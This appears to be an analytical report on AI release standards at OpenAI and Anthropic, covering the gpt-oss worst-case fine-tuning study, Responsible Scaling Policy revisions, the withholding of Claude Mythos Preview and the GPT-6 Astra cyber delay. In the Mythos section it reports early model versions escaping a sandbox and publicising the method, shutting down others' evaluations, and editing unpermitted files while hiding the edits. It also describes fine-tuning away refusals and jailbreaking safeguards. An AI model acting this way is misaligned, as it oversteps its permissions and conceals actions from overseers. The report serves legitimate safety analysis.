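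The closest known use of the promise came in September 2026, when OpenAI refused to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour. Digital Trends reported in *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* that the model had become better at complex tasks, so the decision fit OpenAI's promise to put a behavioural fault ahead of a gain in ability. But internal tests had found this fault, and there is no public example of OpenAI withholding a model when the tests looked good and only people's impressions were bad, as it had also promised in 2025. Digital Trends mentioned neither the 2025 promise nor any written rule behind the decision.

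A company can lose users by keeping such a promise. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that a linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Why OpenAI could not recall an open-weight model

OpenAI could roll back GPT-4o because the model runs on computers that the company controls. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learns in training, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI was preparing two such models under the name gpt-oss. The larger can run on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor and the smaller on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory.

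OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that once the weights are public, attackers can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests or to become better at causing harm. OpenAI cannot then add safeguards or revoke access. Filters and monitoring on its servers would not help, because the model would be running elsewhere.

OpenAI postponed the release twice. Altman attributed the June delay to something "unexpected and quite amazing", not to safety, according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’*. On 11 July, with the launch planned for the following week, he announced another delay to run additional safety tests and review "high-risk areas", and gave no new date. Gizmodo reported his explanation that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back". Aidan Clark, who led research on the model, wrote, "This one can't be deprecated",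 according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). OpenAI released both models on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned.

The company had faced this problem in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. In February it published only the smallest of four versions, fearing that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse. It released the rest in stages over nine months, as *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI said it had grown more confident because it had found minimal evidence of misuse and had learned from its partners and from beneficial uses of the model. OpenAI gave these reasons during the release, but it does not appear to have published a criterion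 in advance, such as how much misuse would stop the next stage.

### How OpenAI estimated the worst case

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out what an attacker could do with it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train an existing one further. They left out AI self-improvement, the third area in OpenAI's framework, because the model was not close to the High threshold in that area.

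First, the researchers rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero while preserving its general abilities. OpenAI therefore could not rely on refusal training to make the release safe, so the decision depended largely on how capable the model could become.

The researchers then trained separate versions for the two fields. For biology, they improved the model's use of a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory procedures with deliberate errors for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 exercises in which a player exploits a flaw to retrieve hidden text.

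### What the tests found

Nobody can safely test whether novices could create a biological threat with a model's help, which is what OpenAI's High threshold concerns, so the company compared gpt-oss with human experts on related tasks:

- In one test, ProtocolQA, models had to correct errors in published laboratory procedures. All of them scored below the expert baseline of 54%.
- Another test used 52 procedures that were not available online. All the models scored below 36.4%, the mark that OpenAI took as an indicative threshold because it was the 80th-percentile expert's score.
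- On multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge, every model beat the 80th-percentile expert, who scored 63%. None beat the experts' most common answers, which scored 80%.
- On long written questions about biological threats, the retrained model exceeded an approximate expert baseline of 20%.

The retrained model scored above some expert baselines and below others, so the verdict depended on how OpenAI combined the test results. One outside reviewer recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that it measured something the other tests did not.

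That choice mattered because o3, an earlier OpenAI model close to the High threshold, had beaten the experts in three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, as METR (2025) pointed out in its review of the methods. o3 also fell short of the experts on the test with unpublished procedures, which made OpenAI less dependent on a single result.

In cybersecurity, the retrained model came within three percentage points of o3 on professional-level exercises. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the retrained model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

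OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would make open models as a group more dangerous. It first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that was already public. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that the retrained gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek on average in its tests. OpenAI later added two Chinese models released during its testing, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the frontier.

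A relative standard like this can become easier to meet while a developer waits, even if its own model stays the same. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of small steps could bring open models to a dangerous level, and recommended considering absolute risk as well. Both the original and the retrained gpt-oss did significantly better than the rival models on the unpublished procedures. But the researchers had not retrained the rivals, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them.

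The researchers' "worst case" was still an estimate. They acknowledged that their training data were limited and their tools simple, and that better data or tools might have produced a more dangerous model.

### Who reviewed the result

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity. METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, who studies hacking by AI agents, assessed the methods as outside reviewers. They saw a draft of the study and details of the training data, and could question the researchers for an hour. OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations it received, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers considered most urgent.

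This review improved the tests. For example, an earlier version of ProtocolQA had overstated the models' performance, and OpenAI reran the models on a corrected version. But OpenAI considered only proposals about drawing out dangerous abilities or adding tests, and only if it could carry them out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure to repeat such large experiments, so OpenAI asked outsiders to check its methods instead. SecureBio also ran its own biology tests on the retrained model. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, whatever they conclude, though some decline payment. It also reviews and approves what they publish. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference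 to differences between the draft study and the published one, but disclosed the removal and said that its conclusions had not changed.

METR's most serious remaining concern was the threshold for High capability. It had asked OpenAI for clear criteria, such as which expert baselines a model would need to exceed, and OpenAI replied that it decides through a "holistic process". When METR asked again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them, the reasons for them or the procedure for registering them. Outsiders therefore cannot verify that OpenAI set the thresholds before testing.

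### The two cases against the elements of a written bar

| Element | GPT-4o update | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Launch checks applied to updates, but OpenAI did not formally approve behaviour | The worst-case tests covered the larger model |
| Measure | No launch test for sycophancy | Biology tests and hacking exercises |
| Pass mark | None for sycophancy | Some published expert scores, but no public rule for combining them |
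| Evidence | Offline tests, a small user trial and testers' impressions | Tests of versions retrained for misuse |
| Safeguards | OpenAI could change the system prompt or restore an earlier version | Refusal training, which an attacker can remove |
| Decision | OpenAI launched despite testers' unease and did not name who decided | The Safety Advisory Group judged the model below High |
| Exceptions | No public rule on when user ratings could outweigh testers' doubts | None needed, since the model stayed below High |
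| After a failure | Rollback, beginning three days after the full release | Did not arise |
| Publication | Two accounts within about a week of the full release | A model card and a study of the worst-case tests |

OpenAI had good reason to demand more evidence for gpt-oss, because it could not undo a mistaken release. But being able to roll back an update does not make a light check sufficient. The GPT-4o update reached ChatGPT's users within two days, and OpenAI took roughly four more to notice the problem and restore the old version. The rollback could not reverse the effects of any advice users had already followed.

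The gpt-oss delay is weak evidence that OpenAI's standard can stop a release. Altman announced the delay to allow time for tests, and the model then stayed below the High threshold. If it had reached High, OpenAI would have needed safeguards that still worked after an attacker retrained the model, and its experiment had shown that refusal training did not survive such retraining. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace, and they called for new methods, such as ways to prevent users from training a model for certain tasks.

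## Anthropic: the Responsible Scaling Policy and the withholding of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, once committed the company to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. The same day, it gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Six weeks later, it announced the model but chose not to release it to the general public, though the policy did not require that decision.

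### A conditional promise to pause

The first version of the policy, from September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which matched levels of dangerous capability with the safeguards each would need. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In the original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that the ASL system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran the company's ability to follow its safety procedures.

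Anthropic itself judged whether that condition held. Even so, the promise covered more than OpenAI's rule for models with High capability, which restricts deployment but lets training continue.

In version 2.0, Anthropic kept the commitment it summarised as "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The first version had required tests every three months, a set share of computing power for drawing out a model's abilities, and a sixfold buffer of further scaling before a model could reach a danger level. Anthropic lengthened the testing interval to six months and replaced the other two numbers with general rules, arguing that the science of testing could not yet support a precise buffer.

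Anthropic also listed its own lapses under the first version. It finished one round of tests three days late and replaced the autonomy tests the policy specified. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out the model's abilities, and one group was not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses minimal. It could report them because the first version contained specific requirements.

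| Version | In force from | Main change for release decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Set safety levels and a conditional promise to pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Kept the promise but made the testing rules less specific |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes and split the AI research threshold in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrowed the list of insiders that ASL-3 security must stop |
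| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Dropped the unilateral promise and introduced regular Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarified the AI research threshold and Anthropic's freedom to pause when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |

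### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Version 2.0 required Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. In May 2025 it could not do so for Claude Opus 4. Unlike with earlier models, it could not clearly rule out that Opus 4 could give people with basic technical training significant help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though it had not concluded that the model could. It therefore launched Opus 4 on 22 May with ASL-3 safeguards, which it had never applied before, and called the step precautionary.

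If a model was on general sale, its ASL-3 safeguards had to withstand intensive attacks by testers. Anthropic had outlined four layers of protection in 2024: access limits, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring for patterns of misuse, and rapid response to new jailbreaks. A separate security standard covered theft of the model's weights.

Eight days before the launch, Anthropic had relaxed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past its safeguards. The argument is reasonable, but the timing makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether Anthropic relaxed the standard because its security fell short.

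Opus 4 is the clearest public example of the policy affecting a release. Anthropic could not show that the model was safe without additional safeguards, so it added them and released the model without announcing a delay.

### What version 3 removed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. For example, one threshold concerns models that could significantly help an expert-backed team create a novel biological weapon. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that these teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of request and to share policy ideas with governments.

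Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, since the public faces the combined risk from every developer's models. It argued that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the most advanced systems. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In a statement to Business Insider, relayed by Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

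According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely saw a broken promise, and some concluded that no developer's safety commitments deserve trust. thezvi also asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. The objection has force because competition was the most foreseeable reason for wanting to break such a promise, so a commitment that a developer can abandon under competitive pressure offers little protection.

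Anthropic's argument also supports continuing to train models more strongly than it supports releasing them. A company that stops training falls behind its rivals, but one that withholds a finished model loses sales and can still use the model for research, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Lost sales could eventually limit its research too, but that harm is slower and smaller than the one Anthropic described.

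Some duties to delay remain in an appendix. They concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as able to automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in fields that affect international security. Two situations require a delay in both development and deployment:

- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
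- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It must then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Neither duty applies in a close race where at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation Anthropic fears. Outsiders would also struggle to check either duty, because Anthropic decides what counts as "clear evidence" or a "strong argument" and may know little about its rivals' safeguards.

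The rewrite did add some checks. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report and any resulting deployment plans. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. These rules make it harder to take a risk without explaining it, but they don't set a level of risk at which Anthropic must stop.

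### The AI research threshold in November 2026

Anthropic treats a model as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In version 3.1 of the policy, it explained that this means AI capabilities would have to improve twice as fast, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough.

Anthropic judged in April that Mythos Preview was below this threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. Its main evidence was that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers. In June it reached the same conclusion about a successor. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and on the models it expected to build, "rather than on what we have observed from current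 models".

Under version 2.0's promise, Anthropic would have needed adequate safeguards in place before it could train or deploy a model over a threshold. In version 3.0, it instead listed what it planned to do:

- run ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers
- keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour
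- assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by studying their internal workings
- become better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to report them
- publish Risk Reports on all this, with a review by at least one disinterested outside expert.

Anthropic had launched the security projects by April. None of the five items is a condition for releasing a particular model, so the November announcement did not oblige the company to hold anything back. The threshold could cause a delay only if one of the two situations in the appendix also applied. The first would be hard to establish. On FrontierSWE v2, one of the coding tests listed in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company's best public model scored 69.9% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 65.5%. That gap is not clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up.

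### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), the company decided against general release largely because of the model's cybersecurity skills. With little human help, Mythos Preview could find zero-days (flaws unknown to a program's maker) and often turn them into working attacks.

Ordinary tests had become too easy to measure these skills. The model solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, on all ten attempts at each. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real open-source software from a general description, it scored 83%, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6.

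A test on the Firefox browser showed a much larger jump. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 50 groups of crashes, with five attempts at each, and asked it to build an attack that could read a secret and copy it elsewhere. Opus 4.6 had exploited such flaws only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic later reported a 70.8% success rate for Mythos Preview.

The test made attacks easier by leaving out some of the browser's normal defences, including the sandbox that contains a compromised page. Nearly all the successful attacks used the same two flaws, so the 250 attempts provide less evidence of the model's range than attacks using more varied flaws would have. Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models after Anthropic removed those two flaws from the test.

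Outside testers had an early version of the model attack simulated computer networks. It completed a corporate network attack that would take an expert an estimated ten hours or more, which no other frontier model had done. The testers concluded that it could autonomously attack at least small business networks with weak security. But their simulations had no active defenders, and the model failed to break into a simulated industrial system or find a new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

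These failures did not establish the limit of Mythos Preview's abilities. The testers reported that its performance was still rising when it reached its maximum text output. By June, the UK government's AI Security Institute had recorded the model completing an industrial control simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

### Limited release through Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, according to DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity*. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, according to Quartz (2026), and later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

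Anthropic guarded against cyberattacks mainly by choosing which customers could use the model. Contracts limited them to cybersecurity work, and classifiers monitored their use for three categories of possible misuse, from searching for flaws to building computer worms. Anthropic did not block requests that set off these classifiers, because defenders need to do many of the same things as attackers. It planned to block the most dangerous kinds of request in any future model for the general public.

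The arrangement gave defenders time to repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model. The amount of time depended partly on other developers. Anthropic did not set a date or a number of repaired flaws at which it would reconsider general release.

### Internal use came first

Anthropic's staff had been using the model since 24 February. Before that, the company ran a 24-hour alignment review for assurance that the model would not damage its systems, and the model passed. This was the first time Anthropic had required such a review before widespread internal use.

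Staff then saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In one behavioural test, a simulated user told the model to escape from a sandbox and contact a researcher. It did so, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. In another, an employee asked it to stop one evaluation, and it shut down other staff's similar evaluations despite warnings to be careful. In a third, it edited files it had no permission to change and kept the edits out of the change history.

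Anthropic acknowledged that when it first let staff use these versions, it had not known how much risk they posed. Its automated tests could not imitate long sessions on networked computers, where the problems occurred, so a day's review was too weak a check for the use that followed. The company changed the model's training and reported no similarly severe incidents with the final version.

These faults were not Anthropic's reason for withholding the model. It considered Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, but probably also the one with the greatest alignment risk, because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. Anthropic reported in a separate risk assessment that staff used the model heavily for coding and generating data. Withholding it from the public reduced the risk of misuse by outsiders but not the risks of internal use.

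### Why this was a judgement outside the policy

Anthropic stated in a footnote to the system card that its decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". But some coverage gave the impression that the model had failed a safety standard. Nolan (2026), for example, wrote in Fortune that Anthropic had initially considered Mythos-class models too dangerous to release.

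The policy's thresholds cover known and novel chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research, but not cyberattacks. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk remained low in the areas covered, and it expected the risk from novel weapons to stay low even if it released Mythos Preview to everyone. A strict application of the policy would therefore have allowed a general release.

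Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework for meeting legal requirements. The framework's definition of catastrophic risk includes incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, and a large cyberattack could do either. But in explaining the release decision, Anthropic cited only its cybersecurity findings, not any requirement in the framework.

It is also unclear who made the decision, because Anthropic wrote only that "we decided" to limit the release. The policy gives the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer the final say on risk assessments and related deployment plans, so they may well have made this decision, but a decision outside the policy need not follow its procedures. Anthropic did not say whether its board voted.

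The policy did allow such a choice. Five days before the announcement, Anthropic clarified in it that the company may pause development or take similar measures whenever it thinks them appropriate. But a release standard has to contain an obligation, and this clause only gives permission. Nobody could have used the policy to predict that Anthropic would withhold Mythos Preview, or to object if Anthropic had released it.

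Anthropic's decision to withhold the model was well supported, because it had evidence of a large increase in a dangerous ability. It also published a detailed system card for a model that most customers could not use, which OpenAI does not promise to do. The case shows why a developer should be free to refuse a release for reasons its policy does not mention. However, Anthropic did not set a rule for the next such model. It could have added a cyber threshold to the policy afterwards, but the three revisions it listed between April and the end of May dealt with other matters.

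*Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required by their RSP*, a post on an online forum, argues that the company missed a deadline for explaining how the model changed its risk assessment. The policy requires this explanation when Anthropic publicly deploys a significantly more capable model, so whether the company missed the deadline depends partly on what counts as public deployment. Anthropic published its analysis with the April announcement, but it had already shared earlier versions of the model with some outside pilot users.

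Under another deadline, which is even harder to check, Anthropic must publish a discussion within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significant risks beyond those of its public models. Staff had been using Mythos Preview for 42 days when the system card appeared, but the 30 days start when the company makes that determination, and outsiders do not know when it did.

### What had changed by June

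On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described as a safer version for general use. Anthropic had trained a new model rather than repairing Mythos Preview, and offered it in two forms. Fable 5 had classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. In Anthropic's apps, these requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had the same weights as Fable 5, but went to vetted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted.

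Results for the two versions in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) show that the new model was at least as good at cyberattacks as the one the company had withheld. The table includes Opus 4.8 because Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 once the classifiers are triggered.

| Test, without safeguards | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox: attempts that produced a full working attack | 70.8% | 88.4% | 8.8% |
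| ExploitBench: average steps completed towards an attack, out of 16 | 9.90 | 10.75 | 5.56 |
| CyberGym: known flaws reproduced in one attempt | 83.1% | 83.8% | 78.1% |

The two Mythos models scored almost the same on CyberGym, and the larger gains were in building complete attacks. Anthropic's confidence in its safeguards had changed since April.

Several groups had tried to break them:

- In a public bug bounty, people made about 100,000 attempts on a version of Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. Two succeeded on individual tasks, and nobody found a universal jailbreak.
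- An automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards.
- The UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for single questions within hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get Fable 5 to carry out several steps of an attack, but not reliably a complete one.

Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. Whether they did depends on what counts as breaking them, because the institute got partial results sooner and was still testing when Fable 5 went on sale. The bounty was also a limited test, because participants could not fully automate their attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. The evidence supports Anthropic's claim that the safeguards were much stronger than before, but the company had not published a pass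 mark for them in April.

Two weeks before the June release, Anthropic changed the policy's threshold for novel biological weapons. In version 3.0, the threshold applied to a model that could "significantly help" threat actors such as expert-backed teams. The new one applied to a model that could substitute for scarce, world-leading specialists. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the new threshold. It acknowledged that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced teams, so Mythos 5 would probably have crossed the original threshold.

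Anthropic had said in April that it would probably revise the wording, because a literal reading already covered many models. It also gave Fable 5 extra biology safeguards despite judging it below the threshold, so the change may have made little practical difference. Still, a customer told only that the model was below the threshold would not know that Anthropic had just changed the threshold.

Anthropic released the new model despite reporting regressions in how it responded to conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with them by changing the standing instructions in its own Claude app, and planned to correct the training in later models.

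### The US government's order

On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a US export control order barring all foreign nationals, including those on its staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to make sure it complied. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

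The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration in which the method revealed a few minor flaws that were already known, and it found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a bypass. It argued that a general standard of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases. Fable 5 could not have met that standard, because the UK institute had found jailbreaks before the launch.

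*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that some observers saw the order as punishment. The Trump administration was already in dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. Others thought the company had invited the order by stressing how dangerous Mythos was. The public evidence does not establish the government's motive. The letter did not cite a published safety threshold that the models had failed.

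The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to an Anthropic notice quoted by Willison (2026), and the company said it would begin restoring access the next day. Anthropic has since kept the same division between its two product lines. Vetted organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2, while the public gets the same underlying model, with more safeguards, as Fable 5.2.

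## OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra: a written threshold that delayed a release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a cyber threshold, which Anthropic's policy lacked when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the threshold. The company paused some of its work on Astra, strengthened the safeguards and began releasing the model on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the finding. People outside OpenAI could have predicted a delay from the framework, but not when it would end, because the company had not published the standard that the safeguards had to meet.

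### What the framework required

The April 2025 framework has two thresholds for cyberattacks. A model reaches High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI released its first model at this level in February 2026. A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

1. With suitable tools, it can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened (well-defended) critical systems and turn them into working attacks, without human help.
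2. Given only a general goal, it can devise a novel attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

At the Critical level, OpenAI needs safeguards during development too, and it must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not specified them as of April 2025, but it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

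To decide whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, staff first identify the ways severe harm could occur. For each one, they choose safeguards, a method of measuring how well each safeguard works, and an "efficacy threshold" it must reach. OpenAI doesn't have to publish these thresholds, and its examples of suitable measures, such as the time taken to fix a known jailbreak, don't include numbers. The Safety Advisory Group then weighs the safeguards against the model's capability, the associated risks and the danger that other companies' models already pose. It advises the chief executive, whose decision the board can reverse.

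Before relaxing its requirements in response to a rival's release, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic welcomed these last promises but did not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rival.

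OpenAI did not announce any such adjustment for Astra. Rivals' models could still have influenced the decision, because the advisory group counts them as part of the existing risk and does not have to disclose how much weight it gives them.

### The clearer limit of 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, set a simpler limit. OpenAI would score each model low, medium, high or critical in several risk areas, before and after adding safeguards. It could release a model only if the score after safeguards was medium or below, and keep developing it only if that score was high or below.

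The forum post *OpenAI preparedness framework* praised the company for committing in advance to tie release and development to test results, but hoped for lower thresholds. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi was also glad the document existed, but found it vague in several places and thought its Critical thresholds were too high.

OpenAI planned to calculate the second score by repeating the capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place. This weakened the limit, because a model that refuses a direct request for an attack scores low on these tests and so looks safe, even if a simple jailbreak would make it comply. In 2025 OpenAI called this approach "flawed" and replaced it with an assessment of each safeguard.

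OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the change brought "stronger requirements" for sufficiently minimizing risk. The critic agreed that the old method was confused, but objected that the new phrase would fit any dangerous ability. The 2023 version had also promised independent audits of the scores, which the critic said OpenAI had ignored. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI brings in outside testers when it judges that a release warrants them.

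Astra shows why the older rule could have been easier to satisfy, despite its clearer limit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that with its ordinary safeguards on, Astra completed only 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit (code that demonstrates an attack on a flaw). The public version might well have scored medium or lower under the 2023 method, without OpenAI having to show that the safeguards could withstand jailbreaks. Daybreak Blue, a version for vetted defenders, completed 92% of the tasks and would have been much harder to release under the old rule.

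### From the first warning to the release

On the evening of 6 August, after several days of tests and expert advice, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The framework required action even without confirmation, because it also calls for extra safeguards on models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical.

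OpenAI isolated Astra's test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the encryption of its weights. It also began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training, and paused any internal work on the model if that work did not yet meet the new security requirements. Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework.

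Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. That may be true of slowing development, but in April Anthropic had already kept Mythos Preview from general release over similar concerns.

On 18 August OpenAI gave more details about the paused work. Many Astra projects were still waiting for staff to move them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment research. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold while researchers gathered evidence from smaller ones. Under the new monitoring rules, staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20%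 as much computing power as the work being monitored.

The large run restarted on 28 August under new safety and security requirements, while some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. OpenAI had intended the large run for future versions of Astra, so this hold delayed those versions more than Astra itself.

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. The company was still carrying out a new round of attacks on those safeguards. It began the release two days later and published the system card the same day, so outsiders could not examine the detailed evidence before the launch. The exact length of the delay is unknown because OpenAI had not announced an earlier release date.

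### Whether Astra met the Critical conditions

The evidence is stronger for the first condition, which concerns finding and exploiting unknown flaws. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in V8, a JavaScript engine used in web browsers. OpenAI warned that the score might be inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead exploited a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a version with 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two zero-days, or previously unknown flaws.

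OpenAI also tested Astra on a real browser and operating system in a laboratory. It gave the model a goal, the source code and common research tools, and let it direct up to 64 subordinate agents. Experts supervised it for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra needed less than 12 hours to develop an attack that gave an ordinary user full control.

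Irregular, a security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

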